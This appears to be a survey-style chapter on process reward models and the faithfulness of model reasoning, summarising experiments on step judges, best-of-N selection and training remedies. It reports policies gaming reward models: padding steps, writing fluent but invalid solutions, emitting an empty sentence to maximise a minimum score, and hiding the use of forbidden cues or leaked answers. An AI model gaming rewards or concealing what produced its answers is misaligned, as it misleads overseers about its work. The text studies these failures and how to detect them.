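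Developers don't always need a judge's stated reasons to be the ones that produced its verdict. If a judge points out a real error in a proof, that is useful however the judge found it. But to predict how the judge will treat the unusual responses that a policy learns to write, developers need to know what its verdicts depend on, and a list of true reasons may not show this.

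## Validity: rewarding each step of the reasoning

In the fraction example, response B cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct answer, 1/4, so an answer checker gives it full marks. A process reward model could catch the invalid cancellation because it scores every step of a solution.

Pan and colleagues distinguish process rewards from outcome rewards by when they are given. An outcome reward is one number given after the last token of the response. Process rewards are a series of numbers, R₁ to R_K, one at the end of each of the K steps, and each depends on the prompt and everything written so far. If a policy goes wrong in the fourth of ten steps, training with process rewards can discourage that step without discouraging the three valid ones before it.

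### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N requires one score per solution, so developers must combine the step scores. Suppose a process reward model scores two three-step solutions to the fraction problem. B copies the fraction, cancels the sixes and states the result. The other solution correctly divides both numbers by 16, but its wording is so clumsy that the reward model lowers the score of every step.

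| Solution | Step scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: cancels the sixes | 0.99, 0.06, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Valid but clumsy | 0.65, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The average ranks B higher, because two harmless steps make up for the bad one. The minimum and the product rank B far lower. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. However, the product penalises long solutions. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36, while their minimum is 0.95.

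In reinforcement learning, the policy may instead receive the sum of its step rewards. It can then increase its total reward by writing more steps. For example, ten restatements of the question, each scored 0.95, add 9.5 to the total. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that step scores are easier to exploit through padding than final-answer checks are, but better at guiding a search through partial solutions.

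### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to get training labels is to have people mark the steps. They often stop at the first mistake, because later steps may depend on it. Marking takes time and expertise, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

*MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, which needs only problems with known answers. A model completes the same partial solution many times. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the last step of the partial solution scores 0.75.

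This score measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. Once B has cancelled the sixes, almost every completion will give the right answer, 1/4, so the invalid step gets a nearly perfect score. A bad step can also score well because the model later corrects the error, and a valid step can score badly because the model can't finish the problem. A judge trained on such labels may learn to rate cancelling digits as valid.

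Other labels come from stronger models or from formal verification tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, and replaces such judges with programs that check each operation against a declared specification. These checks are hard to game but work only where developers can specify in advance what counts as a correct step.

### Two early experiments

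Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. For the second measure, people marked 200 such solutions from each system.

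One policy learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. For both, the system sampled 96 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. In other versions, an outcome or process reward model helped choose among the 96. The process reward model was trained on 1,560 solutions that people had marked.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
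|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

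The first two policies were almost equally accurate, but the one that learned from right answers alone made more invalid steps in reaching them. In one of its solutions, a man uses six face masks a day, and the policy doubles this to 12 for two days because "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both markers had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection were enough, and the 11.4% would be 4.8% or 18.0%.

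This comparison also doesn't test step rewards, because the better policy learned from whole solutions. When Uesato and colleagues used a process reward model, it did about as well as an outcome reward model on both measures. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

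OpenAI followed with a much larger experiment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They mostly chose solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from their current process reward model. Each of these necessarily contained a mistake that the model had missed, so the labels taught it about plausible errors in particular.

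"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the reward model to pick the best of N solutions, rather than to train the policy, and graded only the final answers. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores gave 77.6%. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and maths, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

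The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model to label them. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. This advantage grew with more data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels, found little difference in final answers.

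Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels can help a judge find right answers, but they didn't measure how many of the chosen solutions contained invalid steps. Uesato and colleagues did measure this, and found that two policies with almost equally accurate final answers can differ in how often they reach right answers through invalid steps. They also found that using a reward model to choose among solutions reduced both wrong answers and right answers reached through invalid steps.

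### Finding the first wrong step

Newer benchmarks test step checking directly. In ProcessBench, a judge must identify the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem, or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a judge that never finds an error scores 0.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges that had learned from different kinds of labels.

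| Judge | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Monte Carlo estimates | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo estimates and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None, prompted only | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (TIPS) | Final answers only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 87.9 |

The first two judges started from the same model, and the one trained with human labels scored almost twice as high. They were also trained on different problems, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But a more recent Monte Carlo method also did badly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this method scored 61.7, slightly below the 63.8 it scored with a prompt and no training.

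The most surprising result comes from TIPS, a method that trains a judge without step labels. The judge writes a rationale, marks each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward if the verdict is right, regardless of how it marked the steps. After training on only 3,200 solutions, its F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

An outcome reward had the opposite effect on the judges of chat responses described earlier, whose rationales became vaguer. Fan and colleagues derive a condition that may explain the difference. Measured in bits, the information about the steps in the judge's rationale is at least:

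(uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning) − (uncertainty from the judge's error rate) − (uncertainty about the verdict that remains once every step label is known)

Suppose that right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first glance, so the first term is 1 bit. A judge that errs 10% of the time loses 0.47 bits. If the step labels nearly determine the verdict, leaving 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the rationale must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps. This guarantee disappears for chat responses, because a judge can often guess the verdict from length or style, which shrinks the first term, and step labels don't determine a verdict on overall quality, which raises the third. On tasks in which agents use tools and individual actions only loosely determine success, TIPS raised the same judge's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to just 49.1%.

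### Fluent but invalid steps

A judge that finds the errors in benchmark solutions can still miss the errors a policy learns to write. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited ProcessBench questions or solutions and recorded the change in two process reward models' scores, which run from 0 to 1. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made the solution invalid, either by inserting an unfounded assumption into a step or by changing only the numbers in the question.

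| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. This describes Skywork, whose scores barely changed in response to unfounded assumptions, better than Qwen, which penalised most of them. However, removing the question hardly changed Qwen's scores, so the model seems to check for contradictions but not whether the steps answer the question.

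Training exposed both weaknesses. The researchers used GRPO to train a small Qwen policy on problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, with rewards only from a process reward model. When that model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, although rephrasing had barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores in the earlier test.

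The policy trained against the Qwen reward model reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers had used the minimum of Qwen's step scores as the reward, and a response without any mathematics contains no wrong step. Taking the minimum exposes bad steps, but it can also reward a policy for not attempting the problem.

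These runs are a harsh test, because the policy could solve hardly any of the problems and no answer checker contributed to the reward. An answer checker would have given the empty sentence no reward, but it would also have left the policy with almost no reward to learn from. Developers most want step scores to help on hard problems.

Stress tests can find some of these flaws before training. *EST-PRM* (2026) adds redundant steps, reorders steps that don't depend on each other, and inserts empty words such as "clearly". Each process reward model it tested had a different main weakness, so a developer can't assume that a test of one applies to another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) built attacks into the training. One model learned to write errors that the reward model would miss, while the reward model learned to catch them. The resulting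 reward model improved solution accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing method, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Benchmarks for policies usually count a problem as solved if the final answer is right. A common measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. Joint measures also require the reasoning to be valid. If a policy samples G solutions, and D of them have both a right answer and valid reasoning, then

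CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose four of ten solutions have the right answer but only one of those is valid. For K = 2, Pass@K is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 36/45, or 20%.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how such gaps arise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an outcome reward and, with help from four people, classified the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences; the paper's example is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which the paper calls "miracle steps", the right result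 appeared after a confused derivation that didn't lead to it.

Larger models had the same problem. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning, GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through invalid reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through invalid reasoning. The questions were chosen to invite such reasoning, so these rates overstate how often it occurs in general, and newer models may do better.

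Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a judge that scored the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 solutions reached the right answer by valid reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps became 71% less common. Most of the gain came from answering more problems correctly, since ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores validity, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. The gap between the two measures narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points.

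### Whether outcome rewards are enough

Step judges would matter less if outcome rewards improved the reasoning anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they do. Their argument assumes that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning. If v is the share of responses with valid reasoning, α is the share of those with a right answer, and β is the share of invalid ones with a right answer, the average GRPO advantages are

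valid reasoning: (1 − v)(α − β)/σ

invalid reasoning: −v(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training favours valid reasoning on average.

With v = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, valid reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.0 and invalid reasoning about −0.4. The average for invalid reasoning includes responses that reach the right answer, and each of these gets about +1.2, the same as a valid response that does so. They make up 14% of all responses and a third of the rewarded ones. Training can therefore favour invalid methods that happen to work, which raises β and weakens the incentive for validity. On the four fractions for which cancelling digits works, valid reasoning has no advantage. Wen, Liu and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but accept that a model's existing biases could break their assumption.

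Their experiments are the best evidence for their view. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check each solution several times. On ordinary Pass@K, the original model caught up as K grew, which had led other researchers to suspect that outcome rewards only increase the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training, so it couldn't have memorised them.

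The advantage was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third with many physics problems. When the researchers repeated the training, valid reasoning became more common from the first steps. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its right answers still used flawed reasoning. The small checker is another weakness, because training might have made flawed solutions more likely to pass its checks as well as making solutions more valid. The researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

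Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less favourable results on 40 kinds of puzzle and maths task. They removed the answer from a policy's reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Outcome rewards raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its reasoning was sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix task, for example, the written steps shrank to a vague plan.

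A complete argument can contain a false step, so sufficiency doesn't guarantee validity. But a reader can't confirm that an argument is valid if steps are missing. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for sufficiency, the reasoning became more complete and accuracy stayed about the same.

The two results are compatible. On many of the puzzles where the reasoning was poor, the policy learned just as well when it answered without writing any reasoning, so an outcome reward did little to encourage good steps. But hard AIME problems are difficult to solve without good steps. Outcome rewards seem to improve reasoning to the extent that the answer depends on it, and to leave errors that don't affect the answer.

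### Grading proofs

A proof has no separate answer to check, because the explanation is what the reader wants. The judge has to check every step, because a single gap can invalidate the whole proof. DeepSeekMath-V2, described earlier, did this by running 64 analyses of each proof.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to combine repeated checks of a proof. Its rule rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw. Taking a majority vote instead barely helped. For example, if each check had a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority of five independent checks would notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one would notice it 83% of the time.

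Their best method reads the whole proof first, then checks each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. They tested it on 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, counting a proof as correct only if human graders had given it full marks. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the false acceptance rate fell from about 34% for a single check to 18%. The share of correct proofs it accepted also fell, from 92% to 85%.

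If the checks had been independent, even three would have cut false acceptance to about 4%. The much smaller improvement suggests that the judge misses some errors on every check, even when the check focuses on a short passage, so adding more checks would not catch them.

A strong judge may reject fewer valid proofs than a comparison with human grades suggests. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had accepted. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, six had minor ones, and only four of the objections were baseless. For a weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A policy trained on the weaker judge's verdicts would lose reward for many valid proofs, and repeating the checks would make this worse.

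## Faithfulness: rewarding explanations that report what produced the answer

In the fraction example, responses A and D give the same valid division, word for word. Only A is faithful, because D's model copied the answer from a leaked key. Checking every step would not reveal this, so a judge needs something besides the text to tell them apart.

### Why text alone is not enough

The argument for this has two premises:

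1. A judge that sees only the prompt and the response gives the same reward whenever both are the same.
2. The same response to the same prompt can come from different causes.

Such a judge therefore cannot reward a faithful response more than an unfaithful one with the same wording. The first premise holds because a text-only reward is a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. (A judge that samples its verdicts may score two copies differently, but only by chance.) A and D illustrate the second premise. If the answer key is in the prompt in both cases, x and y are identical, so the reward is too.

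The text of an explanation can still contain evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a solution derives 2/3 and then gives 1/4 as the answer, the answer probably didn't come from those steps. A judge could also learn how often explanations of a certain kind are faithful. Suppose that in 100 responses with the same wording, the model calculated the answer 60 times and copied it 40 times. The best a text-only judge can do is assign each response a 0.6 probability that the model calculated the answer. A policy that switched from calculating to copying would lose no reward as long as it kept the wording.

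A more capable judge has the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to judges that lose information about a response, but with A and D, the judge may capture all the information in the text and still lack the relevant fact.

The policy can gain from this when the prompt forbids the shortcut. If it copies the answer, the judge can penalise the violation when the policy admits it in its text, but a policy that writes out a division instead gets the same reward as one that calculated.

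### Evidence from altered inputs

A model's behaviour across many inputs does reveal causes. If the model answers 1/4 when the key is in the prompt and 2/3 when it isn't, the key evidently mattered, and an explanation that doesn't mention it has left something out. A judge that makes this comparison is using the results of an experiment on the model, so the conclusion about text-only judges still holds. Judges should therefore be given such results along with the text.

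*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. Both use a cue, something in the prompt that points to an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. One experiment removes the cue and checks whether the answer changes, but it misses cases where the model follows the cue and happens to give the same answer without it. For example, a model that still answers 1/4 after the answer key is removed may have copied the answer the first time and calculated it the second. The other experiment changes which answer the cue points to. If the model's answer changes from 1/3 to 1/5 when the key does, the model is following the key.

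Comparing averages over many prompts is easier but less useful for training, because rewards must be assigned to individual responses. Averages can show that a model's explanations often omit a cue it used, but not which explanations do so.

Altered inputs are also limited because they separate two causes only if they include an input on which the causes lead to different answers. A model that always cancels digits but writes out proper divisions would look faithful on the four fractions for which cancelling works. Exposing it would take a fraction such as 12/24, where cancelling the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

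### How reward models favour concealment

Ferreira and colleagues tested text-only reward models in two settings where the prompt contains a forbidden cue. In Math Book, described earlier, the prompt gives an algebra problem with its solution and an instruction not to use the solution. In BiasQA, the model is told not to rely on stereotypes about professions when it chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who had heard good reviews of a toolmaker's service.

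To see how the reward model scored different responses, the researchers had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems. One was wrong, one was right and admitted using the solutions, and one was right and didn't mention them. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored right answers above wrong ones. It lowered the score of those that admitted using the solutions, but only when the prompt forbade using them. The reward model was correctly penalising a visible violation, but this meant that hiding the violation earned a higher reward than admitting it.

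They then used the same reward model for best-of-16 sampling with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 75.2% for a single response to 93.6% for the selected one, while acknowledgement of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In BiasQA, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and acknowledgement rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Part of the gain in Math Book was genuine. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the forbidden solution with one to an unrelated problem, selection still raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6%. Selection slightly reduced the advantage of having the forbidden solution, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The fall in acknowledgement amounts to two or three of the 254 test problems. The Math Book results therefore show that selection did not make the model more open about using the solutions, but they do not show that it made the model use them more.

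BiasQA is stronger evidence. Selection hardly changed the stereotype rate when a neutral word such as "person" replaced the profession (49.1% to 51.5%), but the gap between the two versions of the prompt grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. The reward model was selecting responses in which the profession had influenced the pronoun, although the instruction forbade this and most of the explanations didn't mention it.

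For preference training, the researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present but didn't acknowledge it. Training with the 27B reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA from 13.7% to 20.8% when the model always picked its most probable next token, and from 14.1% to 25.0% for the majority answer among 16 samples. With a smaller 8B reward model, the shares fell to 13.2% and 9.8%. In Math Book, both reward models raised the share, by between 0.9 and 6.8 percentage points. Whether preference training makes explanations less faithful thus depends on the reward model's preferences.

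These shares probably include some false alarms, because any change to a prompt can flip an answer. Before training, the test flagged 24.8% of Math Book responses as unfaithful, but giving the model the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. The model must therefore have answered at least 6.7% of the problems correctly only when the solution was missing. Copying can't explain those flips, and some of the flagged ones may also be accidental.

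### Telling the reward model about the cue

The remedy that Ferreira and colleagues propose turns the removal experiment into an input for the reward model:

1. The policy answers the original prompt.
2. The researchers remove the cue, replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word, and the policy answers again.
3. They compare the two answers.
4. If the answers differ, they add a sentence to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
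5. The reward model scores the response with this sentence included.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer is right (or stereotypical) and the second answer isn't. This avoids some accidental flips, but developers need to know which answer the cue favours. Neither version requires retraining the reward model.

The sentence is added whether or not the explanation already discloses the use of the cue. The table shows how this changes the incentives in Math Book, assuming the answer is right and the experiment correctly detects copying.

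| What the policy did | What it wrote | Text-only reward | Reward with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated | A calculation | High | High |
| Copied | A calculation | High | Lower |
| Copied | An admission | Lower | Lower |

The remedy removes the benefit of concealment by penalising the copying itself. It doesn't reward a response more for admitting the copying than for leaving it out, so it rewards faithfulness only indirectly, by favouring responses that have no copying to conceal.

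In best-of-16 selection with the 27B reward model, the strict version lowered the stereotype rate in BiasQA from 72.4% to 57.5%, closing 71% of the gap to the 51.5% rate without the cue. In Math Book, it lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%, closing 41% of the gap. The simpler version closed 32% of the gap in BiasQA and 9% in Math Book. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the gains came from the experiment rather than from the sentence itself.

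The next table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after preference training with the 27B reward model. "Single" means one response built from the most probable tokens, and "majority" means the most common answer among 16 samples.

| Training | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 14.1% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
| Text-only reward model | 20.8% | 25.0% | 27.2% | 33.9% |
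| Sentence added if answers differ | 10.7% | 7.5% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Strict version | 12.3% | 11.7% | 23.6% | 32.5% |

In BiasQA, both versions brought the share below its level before training. In Math Book, the strict version helped a little and the simpler one made things slightly worse. This may be because a right answer in Math Book earns so much reward that the added sentence can't outweigh it, whereas the two pronouns in BiasQA are otherwise about equally good. The remedy didn't make the model worse at algebra: without access to the solution, the model trained with the strict version got 59.7% of the problems right, compared with 57.7% for the model trained with the text-only reward model and 56.7% before training.

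All of this depends on altered inputs that replace the cue without changing much else. The researchers could make such inputs in these settings, where they knew what the cue was. A developer usually doesn't know which feature of a prompt a model is exploiting, and some features, such as signs of the writer's social class, appear throughout the text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one model search a prompt for features on a list and another rewrite the prompt without them, but they didn't test this.

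Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use the policy's probabilities to detect shortcuts without altering its inputs. After each reasoning step, they make the policy answer immediately and measure how concentrated its probabilities are. A model that works out the answer should become confident gradually, while one that has taken it from a hint is often confident from the start. On maths problems with a hidden hint, this measure identified a small Qwen model's shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o reading the reasoning.

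Zhang and colleagues also tested two reward models on responses to such problems. Among the responses the models accepted, the share with right answers exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in maths and about 7 in code. Adding a plain warning to suspicious responses raised the share of accepted responses that were faithful, while a warning with a percentage worked less well. Nobody has trained a policy on this signal, and it may not work on easy questions, where a model can be confident early because it knows the answer.

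### Rewarding explanations that predict other answers

A different approach rewards an explanation for helping a reader understand the model. An explanation that reports what produced the answer should let the reader predict what the model would answer in slightly different circumstances. Hase and Potts (2026) turned this idea into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

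The policy answers a two-option question that contains a cue, and answers it again without the cue. Another language model, the simulator, reads the original question, the policy's reasoning and its answer, and predicts how the policy answers without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so it has to indicate whether the cue changed the answer. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, shows whether the reasoning helped.

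When the simulator is wrong, the policy gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The method doesn't penalise following a cue, so a policy can follow the Stanford professor cue every time and still earn full reward, as long as its reasoning reports that it did.

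In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion and gave the answer she favoured, but didn't disclose that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that most people would consider eating it unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her perspective, and gave the same answer as before training.

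Hase and Potts scored the method by the geometric mean of two shares, the cue-driven answers that the simulator identified and the other answers that it correctly recognized as not cue-driven. A simulator that never suspects a cue scores 0. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with fewer than 3% false alarms. The gains carried over to cues that weren't used in training. Asking the model for faithful reasoning helped much less, even when the prompt described the test.

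The method worked poorly on other kinds of altered input. Hase and Potts had a model write related questions, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Predictions improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the policy's answers had become more predictable, rather than because its reasoning was more informative. Training on either cues or related questions didn't improve results on the other. Training on cues also helped little with cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

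Task accuracy usually fell by one or two points. The training didn't reward correct answers, and Hase and Potts expect that rewarding them too would prevent the fall.

Much of the improvement came from the rewriting. With reinforcement learning alone, using the same faithfulness measure as the reward, the score on unfamiliar cues levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. The policy's responses also grew from 137 words to 187. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a policy already writes, and policies seldom write that they followed a cue, so the rewritten examples help by including that statement.

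The admission may reflect what produced the answer, or it may just be a phrase the policy has learned to attach to certain prompts. False admissions lower the reward, so the policy must at least have learned when a cue is likely to change its answer. This makes the explanation useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the policy used the stated reasoning to decide. In the donut example, the simulator would make the same prediction if the model had settled on "no" immediately and composed the moral argument afterwards.

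### Teaching disclosure before reinforcement learning

Turpin and colleagues taught disclosure through verbalisation fine-tuning, which uses supervised training rather than a reward. They wanted to know whether the disclosure would persist under a reward that encourages cheating. They collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed a cue without mentioning it. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited Llama's reasoning from the version of the prompt without the cue, adding an admission that the cue had changed the answer. They trained Llama on the edited text, using only two of the seven kinds of cue.

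Reinforcement learning followed. On 90% of the questions, the prompt contained a cue to a wrong answer, and the policy earned a reward for giving that wrong answer. The researchers then measured how often it followed a cue without saying so:

undetected rate = share of answers that follow the cue × share of those that don't admit it

All the policies learned to follow the cues almost every time, so any difference had to come from the second factor. For cues that weren't in the supervised training, the undetected rate was 88% after ordinary training and 6% after verbalisation fine-tuning. A third method, which trained the model to ignore cues, worked well until the reward favoured following them, and its undetected rate ended at 99%.

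During reinforcement learning, the share of cue-driven answers that disclosed the cue rose from 43% to 94%, although the reward depended only on the answer. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already discusses cues can more easily exploit them openly. But by the end of training the model mentioned a cue almost every time, even when the cue hadn't affected the answer. The average of its accuracy on affected answers and its accuracy on unaffected ones peaked at 77% during training and then fell to 57%, where chance is 50%. The disclosures also became less informative. Early ones often included the answer the model would have given without the cue, while later ones mostly noted that a cue existed.

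Accuracy on questions without cues was 73% for the original model and 70% after verbalisation fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the flawed reward then lowered it to about 63%, compared with 65% for the model that had skipped the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning therefore reduced accuracy by two or three points, much less than training on the flawed reward did.

Unlike the reward models in Math Book, the reward in this experiment never penalised an admission. Training against one of those models would probably remove some of the disclosure again. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about any later training that doesn't check for faithfulness.

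### Rewarding a separate report

Developers can avoid that penalty by moving the admission out of the response. OpenAI did this in its work on "confessions" (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises. The model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession. One reward depends on how well it did the task and another on whether the confession is honest, so admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests, the models seldom failed to confess to misbehaviour.

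A judge still needs evidence to check a confession. If a model rewrote a test to make its program pass, the judge can find the change in the record of the model's actions and compare it with the confession. But if the model copied the answer 1/4 and wrote out a division, the record looks the same as if it had calculated the answer, and the judge can't tell an honest denial of copying from a dishonest one without an experiment. Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes a reason to lie, but the text-only argument still applies to the honesty reward.

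*Split Personality Training* also warns that confession training could in theory make the model worse at its tasks, because the same weights produce the answers and the confessions. Its own method trains a small add-on to the network to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answers.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions were also more likely to reveal an objective that their instructions had told them to conceal. This test was fairly easy because the objective was written in the prompt. A model that had acquired an objective through training might pursue it without being able to describe it, in which case rewarding honesty could not get the model to report it.

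### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Instead of rewarding a report of the causes, developers can try to make the written reasoning one of the causes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, measure how much an answer depends on its reasoning by shuffling the lines. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the answer, then

score = ℓ(after the original reasoning) − average ℓ(after shuffled reasoning)

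If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning and 0.3 after each shuffled version, it scores ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. An answer that is equally probable either way scores 0. The method ranks only the correct responses to each problem by this score, then adds a bonus for a high rank or a penalty for a low one.

To test faithfulness, the researchers added hints to questions from 27 datasets and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 20.2% for the original Gemma 3 4B model, 18.8% after training with an outcome reward and 34.0% after training with the added score. Adding the score is the only method here that clearly improved task accuracy. On five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle and game, the model got 46.8% right after training with the added score, compared with 41.8% after training with the outcome reward alone.

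Similar rewards based on cutting the reasoning short, instead of shuffling it, backfired. The policy earned reward when its answer changed after the cut, so it learned to write so little that its answers were close to guesses. Its reasoning averaged between 300 and 350 tokens, compared with about 1,900 for a policy trained with the outcome reward alone, and it acknowledged hints in 11% of cases or fewer. Rewards based on inserting errors into the reasoning taught the policy to correct itself less, so that the errors would carry through to the answer.

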